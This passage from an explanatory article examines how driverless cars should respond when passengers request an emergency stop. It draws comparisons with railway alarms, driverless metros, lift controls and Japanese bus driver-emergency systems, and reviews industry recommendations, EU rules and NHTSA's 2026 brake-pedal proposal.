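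If Waymo is right, the stop request worked as designed but still left the riders frightened. The system ended the trip, while the riders wanted the car to drive on. They may not have known that the button would end the trip, or that the door handle needs two pulls. If Navarro is right, the car stopped in a dangerous place and kept them there, which would be a much more serious failure. In either case, passengers who stop a car need a way to make it continue, and need to know how to open the door.

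### Should the passengers get out?

The passengers in Wuhan could stay in the car and wait, call the police, or open the door and walk. Some who could open their doors were too wary of the traffic to leave and called the police instead, according to The Standard.

Their caution was reasonable, because crossing a 3.5 m lane takes 2.5 s at a normal walking pace, and a car at 80 km/h covers 56 m in that time. A passenger who gets out in the fast lane of a three-lane road has to cross two lanes to reach the edge, and an elevated road may have no footway there.

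Staying inside the stationary car is dangerous too, but a belt, a headrest and the car's body offer some protection. If a car of equal weight hits it from behind at 70 km/h, the stationary car's speed changes by about 35 km/h. The speed of a person on foot hit by the same car would change by the full 70 km/h, and they would probably die.

On a fast road, passengers in a middle lane are usually better off staying in their seats with their belts on and calling the emergency services. They are better off getting out if there is fire or smoke in the cabin, or if the vehicle has stopped right beside the edge of the road, where they can leave on the side away from traffic and stand behind a barrier. The same applies on the hard shoulder, because other vehicles sometimes run into cars there. On a 30 km/h street, they can get out on the pavement side after looking for cyclists.

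The operator can help by telling passengers which door to use and when help will come, as long as the information is accurate. The passenger who read that staff would arrive in five minutes might have decided differently if the screen had shown that the arrival time was unknown.

### Stopping at once or 20 seconds later

Suppose a vehicle can either stop in its lane immediately or drive on at the same speed for 20 seconds and then pull over, braking at 3 m/s² in both cases. The traffic flows in the table are assumptions, and the spare time comes from the earlier calculation for an attentive driver on a dry road.

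| | 30 km/h street | 50 km/h arterial road | Motorway at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and distance to stop in the lane | 3 s, 12 m | 5 s, 32 m | 10 s, 156 m |
| Extra distance before the pull-over begins | 167 m | 278 m | 611 m |
| Spare time for a driver approaching the stopped vehicle | 6.7 s | 4.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Vehicles arriving in that lane in five minutes | 17 | 50 | 100 |

On the 30 km/h street, approaching drivers have plenty of time to react, so an in-lane stop adds little danger. If a bag strap is caught in the door, driving the extra 167 m could kill the person wearing the bag. If a passenger merely wants to get out, waiting 20 seconds does almost no harm and keeps the street open for an ambulance. A car that stops in the lane for an urgent reason should move to the kerb as soon as that reason has passed.

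The arterial road is the hardest case to judge. On a straight stretch in daylight, most drivers will see the vehicle and go round it. At night in the rain, just past a bend, some drivers won't see it, and a passenger who gets out in the lane nearest the centre has to cross the other lane on foot. An in-lane stop therefore makes sense for a danger the vehicle would reach within the next 278 m, such as floodwater or people in the road, but pulling over is better for sickness or a quarrel.

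On a motorway with a hard shoulder, pulling over is better than stopping in the lane in nearly every case. Stopping in the lane still takes ten seconds, and it leaves the occupants where an approaching driver has about one second to spare. The exceptions are when there is a danger directly ahead or the vehicle can no longer steer to the shoulder.

On a road without a hard shoulder, a car may not find anywhere to stop within 20 seconds. National Highways has added 151 emergency areas to its all-lane-running motorways, but where two are a mile apart, a car that has just passed one needs 53 seconds at 110 km/h to reach the next. If a passenger feels ill, driving on to the next area is still much safer than stopping in the lane. But a car heading towards a road crew should brake where it is, because 53 seconds is far too long to wait.

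## What have railways, lifts and buses learned from passenger stop controls?

Railways had to choose between stopping at once and continuing to a better place long before driverless cars existed. On older trains, pulling the passenger handle directly applies the brakes, wherever the train is, by letting air out of a pipe that runs the length of the train. Stopping on open track usually does little harm because the signals keep the next train out of the occupied section. But stopping in a long tunnel can be the worst response if a carriage is on fire.

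### From a brake handle to a request

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1302/2014* (2014) sets technical rules for new locomotives and passenger trains in Europe. When a passenger pulls the alarm handle between stations, a light and a sound in the cab alert the driver, who has 10 seconds (plus or minus one) to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes automatically. A driver who acknowledges the alarm can carry on to a suitable place to stop. The driver can also override the automatic braking after it has begun.

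At a platform, the handle still works as a brake. If a passenger pulls it while the train is standing or just leaving, the train brakes immediately, and the driver can cancel the braking only once the train has stopped. A train counts as leaving from the moment its doors lock until part of it has passed the end of the platform. SIST's *Railway applications* (2022), the Slovenian edition of the European standard for these alarms, also provides for an automatic stop at a platform or when the driver does not acknowledge the alarm.

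The platform rule makes sense because the most likely emergency there is a person caught in a door. A train that accelerates at 0.8 m/s² for ten seconds drags that person 40 m and reaches 29 km/h. Stopping at a platform also does little harm, since passengers can get out and staff can reach them. Further along the line, a driver who has not answered after ten seconds may be ill, which is a good reason for the train to brake automatically.

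Germany has an emergency-brake override, the *Notbremsüberbrückung*, which lets a driver cancel braking triggered by a passenger and take the train out of a tunnel or off a bridge before stopping. Such overrides became important with the high-speed lines that Germany opened in 1991, which have many long tunnels. The longest, the Landrücken tunnel, is 10.8 km long. A train at 200 km/h runs through it in just over three minutes, while passengers who get out in the middle may have to walk more than 5 km. The override is now an ordinary part of alarm design, and *Passenger alarm*, a document from the EU's rail agency (ERA), lists it among the subjects that rules on these alarms cover.

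An override helps only if the train can still move, so the European regulation also requires passenger trains to be able to keep moving to a place firefighters can reach.

The Eschede disaster showed that delay in stopping a train can also kill people. On 3 June 1998 a steel wheel tyre broke on a German high-speed train and came up through the floor of a carriage. A passenger went to find the conductor instead of pulling the handle, and the conductor wanted to see the damage before stopping the train. It derailed about 6 km after the tyre had broken, and 101 people died. At 200 km/h the train covered that distance in 108 seconds. Braking at 1 m/s², it would have needed about 1.5 km to stop, so pulling the handle within the first 80 seconds might have prevented the derailment. A ten-second wait for the driver would have used little of that time, but looking for a member of staff used all of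 it.

### What a driverless metro does

A driverless metro has no staff on board to acknowledge the alarm. The European standard for urban rail, CEN's *Railway applications*, covers a link between passengers and either the driver or an operations control centre. Staff at the control centre can talk to the person who raised the alarm and often see the carriage on camera.

Driverless metros typically stop at once if a passenger uses the stop control while the train is still beside the platform. Between stations, the train usually continues to the next one and waits there with its doors open, because help can reach a platform much more easily than a tunnel. If stations are 1 km apart and the train averages 40 km/h, this takes at most 90 seconds. Details differ between cities, and a serious fault or a forced door may still stop the train on the spot.

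When nobody answers, a main-line train brakes because the driver may have collapsed. The metro train instead continues to a place its designers chose in advance, because a lack of response from the control centre doesn't indicate whether the train can drive.

### Why lifts lost their stop buttons

Many lifts once had a stop button that anyone inside could press. It was most useful in lift cars with open or latticed sides, where a hand or a coat could catch on the wall of the shaft. Solid walls, and doors that must lock before the lift moves, removed most of that danger.

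Lift passengers still pressed the stop button by mistake or for fun and stranded themselves between floors, and an attacker could use it to hold a victim there. The American lift code, ASME A17.1, now rules out an emergency stop switch for passengers in an ordinary enclosed lift and requires a stop switch that needs a key or sits behind a locked cover. The European standard EN 81-20 puts stop switches where technicians work, such as the pit and the roof of the car. Passengers keep an alarm button that connects them to a rescue service.

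A lift passenger rarely gains anything by stopping between floors. At 1 m/s, with floors 3 m apart, the lift is at most three seconds from the next landing, where the passenger can walk out. Lift codes had largely ended the pairing of stop and call buttons for passengers by the time the robotaxi industry compared its own controls to them.

### The button on Japanese buses

Japan's buses offer the closest comparison, because they share the road with other traffic and let a passenger stop the vehicle when the driver can no longer drive. Drivers who become unfit while driving cause 200 to 300 accidents a year in Japan, according to *ドライバー異常時対応システムについて*, an overview by the transport ministry (MLIT). After a bus crash on the Hokuriku Expressway in March 2014, the ministry set up a working group on large buses to address such cases, according to its report of November 2015. MLIT issued a guideline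 in 2016, and the first coaches with a passenger stop button went on sale in July 2018.

Those coaches were Hino Selegas. ABC magazine (2018), an Australian bus trade publication, described a switch near the driver's seat and others above the left and right front passenger seats. Mitsubishi Fuso fitted its 2019 Aero Star city bus with buttons beside and behind the driver's seat and in the front row of the passenger area. The bus company Echigo Kotsu (越後交通) tells passengers in *ドライバー異常時対応システム(EDSS)搭載 新型バス導入について* (2020) that the button's shape and position depend on the manufacturer.

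A switch at the front of a bus is near passengers who can see the driver, but it is hard to reach from the back when the bus is crowded. Somebody 8 m away needs perhaps eight seconds to walk forward, and longer if the aisle is full. On the buses that a Japan Bus Association poster describes, passengers must also open a cover before pressing the switch.

On a bus without such a button, passengers have to find another way to stop it. Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported that a bus driver in Singapore fainted on 14 September 2026 as he approached a stop. He had braked first, and the bus had run against the kerb. A passenger had time to climb across into the driver's seat and pull the handbrake only because the bus was already moving slowly. She found the handbrake quickly because a sticker reminded drivers to use it.

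### What happens after the press

Under MLIT's *ドライバー異常時対応システム（減速停止型）基本設計書* (2020), the current version of the design guideline, a passenger's press of the button triggers a warning to the driver that the system has started. A healthy driver can cancel the stop with a release switch. If the driver does not respond, the bus begins to brake after a delay that should normally be at least 3.2 seconds. Manufacturers may shorten the delay if drivers have trained to respond faster, and may omit it when the driver presses the button.

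According to MLIT's report on the project, the ministry took the 3.2 seconds from an earlier driver-assistance guideline, which gives it as the reaction time to a cautionary warning. While the bus is moving, only the driver may cancel the stop. The ministry saw no good reason for a passenger to cancel it and did not trust the system to judge whether the driver had recovered.

Once braking starts, the accelerator stops working, because a collapsed driver may be slumped on the pedal. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes precedence. A collision-avoidance system also takes priority over the requested stop, which resumes when that system has finished. This is close to the rule proposed earlier for a driverless car, in which pressing the stop switch never weakens the braking. The system may steer to keep the bus in its lane, but does not look for a better place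 to stop.

The bus must brake at no more than 2.45 m/s², while the limit for passenger cars with fewer than ten seats is 4 m/s². Japan has since adopted a United Nations steering equipment rule that covers such emergency functions. It calls for a warning at least 5 seconds before the intervention and a deceleration of at most 4 m/s², according to MLIT's *リスク軽減機能(ドライバー異常時対応システム)に関する基準（UN-R79）* (2021).

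The table shows how far a vehicle travels after the warning starts if it waits the minimum time and then brakes at the limit.

| Speed | Japanese bus guideline, before braking | Japanese bus guideline, in total | UN rule, before braking | UN rule, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 27 m | 41 m | 42 m | 50 m |
| 50 km/h | 44 m | 84 m | 69 m | 94 m |
| 80 km/h | 71 m | 172 m | 111 m | 173 m |
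| 100 km/h | 89 m | 246 m | 139 m | 235 m |

At town speeds, the bus travels farther during the warning than while braking. Neither set of limits would help a child who runs out ahead. They were not meant to, since the guideline deals with a driver's sudden illness, not a driver's mistakes.

### Standing passengers and the traffic behind

MLIT took the deceleration limit of 2.45 m/s² from its guideline for adaptive cruise control because it was concerned about rear-end collisions, not to protect standing passengers. For buses with standing room, the ministry adds that the deceleration must take account of possible falls, but it gives no separate limit.

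By the earlier estimate, a person standing without support begins to tip at about half that limit. But if a bus with an unconscious driver braked at only 1.2 m/s² from 50 km/h, it would need 80 m to stop instead of 39 m. Instead of gentler braking, the guideline relies on an audible warning, which buses with standing room must sound before they brake so that passengers can grab a handrail or sit down. The Japan Bus Association's poster tells passengers to expect the stop about three seconds after the alarm begins.

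Three seconds may be enough for someone near a handrail to grab it, but not for a frail person halfway down the aisle. MLIT lists 61 injury cases inside buses in the Kanto region in 2023, and 32 of them happened during braking. In another case, a passenger in their nineties stood up while the bus was moving and was badly hurt in a fall when it slowed gently for a traffic jam. These cases show that no useful deceleration is safe for every standing passenger. However, they happened on ordinary journeys, and the list does not give the number of trips, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people a requested stop would injure.

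To warn drivers behind, the bus must flash its hazard lights, show its brake lights and sound its horn or a similar alarm as it slows. Flashing or sounding a warning before it slows is optional. The ministry had a reason not to rely on long warnings, because more notice did not make following drivers less likely to hit the bus in a 2014 driving-simulator study. Some slowed down and then accelerated again. Simulator work by the same laboratory suggested that braking in steps could let the vehicle behind get closer, so the guideline does not recommend that either.

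After the stop, the bus stays where it is until the driver or rescuers release the system. MLIT wants them to move the bus to a safer place soon after checking that it is safe to move. A leaflet from the Chubu District Transport Bureau (2019) asks passengers to apply the parking brake, call the police or fire service, and stay on the bus unless they have good reason to leave.

The ministry's later guidelines go beyond stopping in the lane and describe a system that can change lanes and pull over. The version for ordinary roads can also avoid stopping at junctions and level crossings, where MLIT saw a risk of secondary accidents. Unlike the robotaxi companies, MLIT specified how long a pull-over may take. The version for ordinary roads has up to 60 seconds to stop the vehicle, while the motorway version has 180 seconds, plus any time it needs to get past a merging area.

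### Pranks and missing figures

The Japanese design took misuse into account from the start. MLIT's press release of March 2016 gives pranks as the reason for warning the driver before a passenger's press takes effect. The Japan Bus Association's poster says in Japanese and English that it is against the law to use the switch when the driver is well. Railways have relied on penalties for much longer. A British Act of 1868 required a means of communication on trains that ran more than 20 miles without stopping, and set a fine of up to £5 for using it without good cause.

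A threat of prosecution may also deter a passenger who is unsure whether the driver is ill or just leaning over. According to the guideline, anyone who uses the button properly is free of liability under the Civil Code's provision on acting for others in an emergency, and does not need the other passengers' consent. The ministry wants notices on board to explain who is responsible, but the association's poster includes the prohibition and omits the assurance about liability.

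None of these documents gives a rate of false or malicious presses, so it is hard to judge whether the precautions are proportionate. Even rare misuse could outnumber genuine emergencies. Suppose an operator has 1,000 buses, one driver collapses each year, and each bus has one prank press every ten years. That makes 100 prank presses a year for one real emergency. If healthy drivers cancel 95 of the pranks in time, five unneeded stops remain.

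The ministry acknowledges that data on driver emergencies are hard to collect, and in November 2020 it published a specification for a recorder that could help. The device would log who or what triggered the system, whether the driver responded, and how hard the bus braked. Fitting it is voluntary. The basic items recorded for a simple stop in the lane don't include the distance to the vehicle behind, although manufacturers may add it. Investigators would need that distance to tell whether a press nearly caused a rear-end collision.

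### Do the comparisons hold for a driverless car?

Trains can brake when nobody answers a passenger alarm because signals hold back the next train. Cars have no such protection, and in an overload like the one in San Francisco, the same rule would stop many of them in their lanes. The metro's practice of continuing to a known place suits fast roads better, though the distance to that place may be unknown. The platform rule is easier to apply to cars. If a passenger presses the switch just after the car leaves the kerb, the car should stop at once, in case a strap is caught in the door.

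The case against passenger stop buttons in lifts applies only partly to driverless cars. An attacker who controls the button poses a similar danger in both. But a passenger can usually get out of a stopped car if traffic allows, whereas someone in a lift stopped between floors has to wait for help. The button could also be removed from lifts because walls and locked doors had dealt with the hazards it was for. Roads can't be enclosed in that way, so a car can still drive into floodwater or towards a road crew.

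Japanese buses give the driver 3.2 seconds to cancel a passenger's emergency stop request, but a robotaxi has less reason for this delay. Bus passengers press the button because they think the driver is unfit to drive, and a driver who cancels the request has shown that they were wrong. In a robotaxi, the passenger may be pressing because the automated driving system (ADS) has made a mistake. If the ADS could cancel the request, a faulty system could overrule the person who had noticed the fault. A remote operator could be a more independent check, but would struggle to understand the scene in 3.2 seconds. Passengers who are seated and belted also need less time to brace themselves. At 50 km/h, a robotaxi would travel 44 m during the delay for little benefit except protection against accidental presses, which a cover over the button could also provide.

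The limit on braking carries over to robotaxis much better, because the same drivers follow both buses and robotaxis. The distracted driver in the earlier example could cope with braking of at most 2.7 m/s². The Japanese limit for buses is just low enough for that driver to avoid a collision, but the limit for cars is too high.

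## What should the vehicle do when a passenger asks it to stop?

For most stop requests, the vehicle should probably start slowing at once and stop in the safest place it can reach within a few seconds, or in its lane if there is no such place. An industry group recommended something close to this in 2019, and European law supports a similar approach. Companies and regulators disagree more about whether passengers need a stop control at all, who may overrule a passenger's request, and how much of this the law should decide.

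### Four ways to respond

In the simplest design, the vehicle brakes in its lane as soon as a passenger presses the button. A passenger who has seen something that the automated driving system (ADS) missed has no time to explain it, and a button that always does the same thing is easy to understand. But the vehicle then brakes the same way on a quiet street and in the middle lane of a motorway, regardless of what its sensors detect behind it.

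Alternatively, the ADS can choose the safest place that it can reach quickly. The passenger knows that something is wrong, but the ADS has more information about the surrounding traffic. How well this works depends largely on how much time the ADS is allowed. At 50 km/h, a vehicle braking at 3 m/s² needs 32 m to stop. Stopping in a bay 60 m ahead takes two seconds longer than stopping in the lane, which is worth the delay to get out of the traffic. A bay 200 m ahead takes 12 seconds longer, which may be too long if the cabin is on fire. If the designer sets no time limit, the emergency stop becomes an ordinary pull-over, which is what most robotaxi services offer now.

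A company may prefer to have a remote operator check each request before the vehicle responds, to filter out pranks and mistakes. But if the operator takes 20 seconds to answer and another 15 to understand the problem, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 490 m before it begins to brake.

The company could also leave out a dedicated stop control. A driverless vehicle ought to be safe without its passengers' help, and any stop control will lead to some unneeded stops, which is partly why lift passengers no longer have one. A rider who wants to get out early can change the destination. However, leaving out the control only works if the ADS rarely makes the kind of mistake that took Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes. A frightened passenger with no stop control may also try to open the door while the car is moving.

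The vehicle can combine these responses by starting to slow and calling the operator at the same time. The operator then only has to intervene when a request is bad, and the other requests do not have to wait for approval.

### The 2019 procedure, step by step

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium wrote its recommendations for driverless ride-hailing vehicles. After a passenger requests an emergency stop, the vehicle should proceed as follows:

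1. It looks for an immediately available place to stop that keeps the risk low, disturbs traffic little and, if possible, is outside the traffic lanes.
2. If it finds none, it makes a controlled stop in its current path or lane.
3. It may switch on its hazard lights and warn the passengers, by text or voice, that other vehicles could be passing close by.
4. It may stay there until somebody with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to go on.
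5. If it could be there indefinitely, it needs a way of holding itself still that does not depend on its own power supply.

The ADS continues to monitor its surroundings throughout, so a stop request does not switch off collision avoidance. The consortium also allowed a vehicle with suitable cabin sensors to make the in-lane stop without a passenger's request. This could help a passenger who cannot reach the button, but a false alarm would leave the car standing in traffic.

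The weak point is the word "immediately" in the first step, because the consortium gave no limit in seconds or metres. One company could take it to mean three seconds and another thirty. The consortium also warned against stopping too quickly but gave no deceleration rate.

The vehicle can slow down while it searches for a better place to stop, so that it travels less far if it finds none. Suppose the ADS needs two seconds to decide that there is nowhere better. If the car continues at 50 km/h during that time and then brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 60 m, 28 m further than if it had braked at once. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s² while searching and then at 3 m/s², it stops after about 45 m. A following driver can easily cope with the gentler braking, and if the ADS does find a place, the car has lost only about 11 km/h.

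### The 2020 practice accepts a phone call instead

A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommended that every fleet-managed Level 4 or 5 vehicle have an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. Edward Straub, the group's executive director, defined the two functions in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). An emergency stop lets the passenger command the vehicle to make a controlled stop, after which fleet staff may restart it. An emergency call lets the passenger contact the staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

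A vehicle with only a call button therefore follows the 2020 practice but not the 2019 recommendations, whose first principle is that passengers should always have a reasonably accessible emergency stop. The 2020 group explained that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against unexpected outcomes in traffic, which may be why the group could agree only on a choice between an emergency stop and a call button.

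The choice makes sense if Straub was right to expect that fleet vehicles would handle driving problems and their own faults, and that passengers would want to stop for reasons "completely unrelated" to how the vehicle drives. A call is often enough for illness or harassment, but not when the vehicle is driving dangerously. Nobody answered Elliot Slade and his fiancée while their car sped through a closed freeway lane. A call button is a poor substitute for a stop control until such errors become very rare.

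The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also wanted to build public trust by giving passengers some control. This is a weaker reason than safety, because a button that hardly affects the vehicle could also build trust, at least until a passenger needed it and found that it did little.

ANSI adds that the emergency functions should be noticeably different from ordinary changes to a trip, such as a new route. Tesla's Cybercab may not meet this recommendation, since its STOP button does the same thing as its "Pull Over" icon.

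### How to prevent mistaken presses without blocking real ones

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguishes misuse, when passengers misunderstand the system, from abuse, when they deliberately defeat its safety measures. It presumes that any use of the stop button outside an emergency is misuse or abuse, although it lets passengers judge what an emergency is. This leaves little room for honest mistakes. A passenger who presses the button because the car seems not to have detected a child has acted reasonably, even if it was about to brake.

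One deterrent it suggests is a switch that takes two motions to activate, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. This stops an elbow, a bag or a toddler from halting the car. If the extra motion takes one second, the car travels 14 m further at 50 km/h. This delay is much shorter than the 3.2-second warning on Japanese buses, but it could still matter if a person is ahead. The designer could avoid most of the delay by making the first press start a pull-over with gentle braking and a second press change it to an in-lane stop. However, passengers would have to know about the second press, and in a panic they might press twice without intending an in-lane stop.

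Placement involves a similar conflict. A ceiling button is out of reach of small children and away from passengers' elbows, but some wheelchair users and short adults cannot reach it either. A button between the seats is easier to reach but also easier to press by accident. In general, a control that is difficult for a four-year-old to use is also difficult for an adult with weak hands.

The consortium asks developers to consider passengers whose disabilities might prevent them from using the stop, but does not explain how to reconcile this with the deterrents. Offering two ways to request a stop would help. A spoken command suits passengers who cannot lift an arm, though it may fail in a noisy cabin or when a passenger's speech is unclear. A phone app can work with a passenger's own accessibility settings, provided the phone is within reach. Blind passengers need buttons with recognisable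 shapes, like Motional's, and spoken confirmation that the vehicle has accepted the request.

Warning labels can prevent misunderstanding if they describe what the vehicle will do. A passenger on a motorway would learn where the vehicle will stop from a label reading "Stops in lane", but not from one reading "Emergency use only". The consortium thought research might show a need for policy measures like those for emergency stops on trains, but penalties could also deter honest passengers, as on Japan's buses.

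The passenger also needs immediate feedback. The consortium suggests braking that the passenger can feel straight away, or a spoken message that the vehicle is about to stop. Braking is better because passengers understand it whatever language they speak, and it stops the vehicle sooner. A passenger who notices no change after a few seconds may press again, phone for help or reach for the door. If the vehicle is going to drive on for a while, it should announce roughly how long, for example "Stopping at the next safe place, in about 15 seconds".

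The consortium left to further research whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop. A passenger has good reason to cancel after knocking the button by accident, or on realising that the car is about to stop on a railway line. But if one passenger is attacking another, the attacker can cancel the victim's request. One compromise is to let a second command turn an in-lane stop into a pull-over without restoring the original trip. Somebody who pressed the button by accident then loses a minute or two, and a victim still gets a stop, though a later one, and a call to the operator.

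Deciding who may restart the vehicle is easier if moving a short distance and continuing the trip need different permissions. A car on a level crossing should be able to clear the tracks without waiting for anyone, but the rest of the trip can wait until a person has asked the passengers what happened. The European Commission's rules contain a limited version of this distinction. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, an operator may ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed the vehicle takes 30 seconds to travel 50 m, which is adequate for reaching a side street but slow for leaving a motorway lane.

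### Children, drunk passengers and slow operators

In *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), an excerpt from his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, asks how far passengers should be able to override the vehicle. A human driver may stop almost anywhere and accepts responsibility for the consequences. A driverless vehicle may have nobody aboard who can take that responsibility, and its passengers may be children or drunk.

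Koopman thinks an eight-year-old should probably not be able to get out in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to tell the vehicle to stop before it enters floodwater, or to leave a smoke-filled cabin with a younger sibling. Any age limit will be arbitrary near the cutoff, since it would be odd to refuse a request from someone one day short of 18 and accept it the next day.

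One reply is that asking to stop takes much less judgement than getting out. If a child asks to stop on a motorway and the ADS drives to the hard shoulder, the mistake has done limited harm. The vehicle can therefore accept a stop request from anyone but have stricter rules for unlocking the doors. This only partly solves the problem, because the doors must open in a fire whatever the passengers' ages, and a determined child could claim that there is one. If a child can't safely sit in a car with a working door, the operator should not carry that child alone. With the age limit applied to travelling alone, the button can work the same way for everyone.

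Koopman asks whether the vehicle should disable the override for drunk adults, or whether the law should forbid them to enter a vehicle that has one. Both would defeat part of the purpose of driverless taxis, since people who have been drinking have some of the best reasons to take one. A drunk passenger can also still notice a real emergency, such as the smell of smoke. And a system that judged drunkenness by slurred speech or unsteady movement might disable the override for someone having a stroke. It seems better to leave the override working and accept more unneeded stops, and to limit their harm by stopping out of traffic where possible.

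He also considers a passenger who wants to get out at a red light before the end of the trip. The car has already stopped, so the only decision is whether to open the door. If the passenger is a sober adult and the car is next to the pavement, it is hard to see a good reason to refuse. If the passenger is a child whose parent entered the destination, the operator would at least want to speak to the parent, and the light may well turn green before that happens.

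Companies could leave all these decisions to remote operators. Koopman objects that this is expensive and hard to scale up, and that waiting for an operator can make an urgent situation more dangerous. He expects the problems to be worse on New Year's Eve and during natural disasters.

Disasters are difficult because many passengers may call an operator at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 occupied cars and 20 operators, and each call lasts four minutes. If passengers in 100 of the cars call at the same time after an earthquake, 20 callers get an answer immediately and the last 20 wait 16 minutes. To answer everyone immediately, the company would need 100 operators, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

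The best way to meet this objection is to have the vehicle stop, preferably out of traffic, before the operator answers. This does not help passengers who want a stopped vehicle to move, as in another of Koopman's cases, where someone is trying to break in at a traffic light. They need a different control, or an operator who answers quickly.

Koopman concedes that no policy will be perfect but argues that "not setting a consistent policy is also a policy choice". Consistency matters especially for taxis, because a rider may use three companies' cars in a week and should not have to learn what each button does in an emergency.

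### European law requires a way to ask

The European Commission requires fully automated vehicles to give their occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. This description is based on the regulation as adopted in 2022, which the Commission has since amended. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

This requirement fills a gap in the ISO standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, which does not specify what may trigger one. In the EU, a passenger's request should be able to trigger a manoeuvre even when the ADS is working normally. But the Commission does not specify how quickly the ADS must respond or whether it may refuse.

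During the manoeuvre, the vehicle must slow to a stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s². The Commission allows harder braking if the ADS or the vehicle has failed severely, but does not mention an exception for a passenger's emergency. If the ADS has overlooked a child in the road, the longer stopping distance caused by this limit may determine whether the car hits the child. In every other kind of emergency, the limit mostly protects people, including those in the vehicle behind.

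A stricter limit applies to ordinary driving with standing or unbelted passengers. The combined horizontal acceleration from braking and cornering may not exceed 2.4 m/s² or change faster than 5 m/s³. A shuttle therefore needs about half a second to reach full braking and stops from 30 km/h in roughly 16 m. In a bend that already produces 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, only about 1.9 m/s² remains for braking.

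The limit is close to Japan's for buses, and an unsupported standing passenger could still fall. The Commission accepts that the vehicle may exceed the limit when the risk justifies it, for example during an emergency operation, which it defines as a response to an event that requires prompt action to prevent harm to health or property. A fire in the cabin clearly qualifies, but the ADS may detect only that somebody has pressed a button. In a shuttle with standing passengers, staying within the limit would be sensible unless the ADS itself detects a danger that requires harder braking.

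The Commission also requires automatic doors to unlock by themselves in an emergency, once the vehicle has stopped and it is safe. Passengers must also have a way out of a stationary vehicle through a door or an emergency exit. This second requirement matters if the cabin is filling with smoke on a fast road, where the ADS might never classify unlocking the doors as safe.

If the vehicle's safety depends partly on a remote operator, passengers must be able to call the operator over an audiovisual link marked with an unambiguous sign. The operator must be able to see the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings and to open powered doors. European passengers in such vehicles should therefore get both a stop function and a call function, whereas either one is enough under American industry practice.

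The rule on moving off again suits technical faults better than passenger requests. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. A self-check that can confirm a sensor is working again cannot establish that two passengers have stopped fighting, so somebody should speak to the people inside after a requested stop.

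The Commission requires the ADS to record events such as the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and input from a remote operator, but not a passenger's request to stop. If the request leads to a manoeuvre, it may be recorded as the reason. If the ADS does not act on the request, there may be no record of it, and an investigator would have only the passenger's word.

### The American proposal to remove the brake pedal

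The US brake standard for light vehicles, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, requires a foot pedal. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to keep that requirement only for vehicles with manual driving controls, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. Vehicles without them would have to activate their brakes through onboard systems, so a company could not rely entirely on braking signals from outside the vehicle. The required stopping distances would stay the same.

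NHTSA confirmed to Jalopnik, in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, that it expects vehicles without a brake pedal to give passengers another way to direct them to stop, and that the method will vary between manufacturers. However, in a footnote quoted by Sidley, the agency wrote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should give that direction or how the automated driving system should respond. It plans to address the matter through its authority over safety defects for now, and later through performance standards for automated driving.

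NHTSA objects to pedals because a passenger could press one, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the ADS (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). This objection is much weaker against a stop button, because the ADS can still control where the vehicle stops and how hard it brakes.

The proposed braking test would not show whether such a button works well. Crowell & Moring report that, for a vehicle without a brake pedal, the stopping distance would be measured from the moment the system transmits its electronic braking command. The test would exclude any delay between the passenger's press and that command, so a car could pass and still take 20 seconds to act on a stop request. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes the update as ensuring that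 automated vehicles can physically stop when commanded, but the command tested comes from the automated driving system, not the passenger.

Two other parts of the proposal affect passengers who want to stop. The warning light for a brake fault would have to be visible from every seat, so that people can decide whether and how to use the vehicle. Some will see it come on during a trip, when the obvious response is to ask the car to stop. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle by mechanical means alone, for five minutes on a 20% slope in the test. This is similar to the last step of the 2019 procedure, which requires a stopped vehicle to stay still even if it loses power.

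### Objections to leaving the details open

In a comment to NHTSA, AAMVA (2026), the association of American and Canadian officials who license drivers and register vehicles, asked the agency to set concrete requirements before removing manual controls. It argued that vehicles would have an on-board braking system and a separate control for passengers, with no common rules for how the two work together. It also wanted passengers and first responders to keep manual brakes that take priority in an emergency.

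AAMVA's request for common rules is easier to support than its request for manual brakes. For example, a rule that pressing the stop switch must never weaken the braking would not force companies to use any particular switch. A manual brake that overrides the ADS would bring back the misuse that NHTSA wants to prevent, and could interrupt a swerve that the passenger does not understand.

Before regulators start removing controls, "there needs to be a mechanism to say, 'I want off of this ride,'" Shaun Kildare of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told Axios (*Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era*, 2026). Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, welcomed the new rules and said it would be "a dereliction of duty" for the federal government not to write them. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal for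 a broader reason, that enforceable safety standards should come before deployment (*NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments*, 2026). It did not discuss stop requests.

NHTSA has a reasonable case for waiting to write a rule. Nobody yet knows which design works best, and a detailed rule could keep a bad one in use for decades. American safety standards must also be objective, and it would be hard to write an objective test for whether a vehicle has chosen the safest place to stop.

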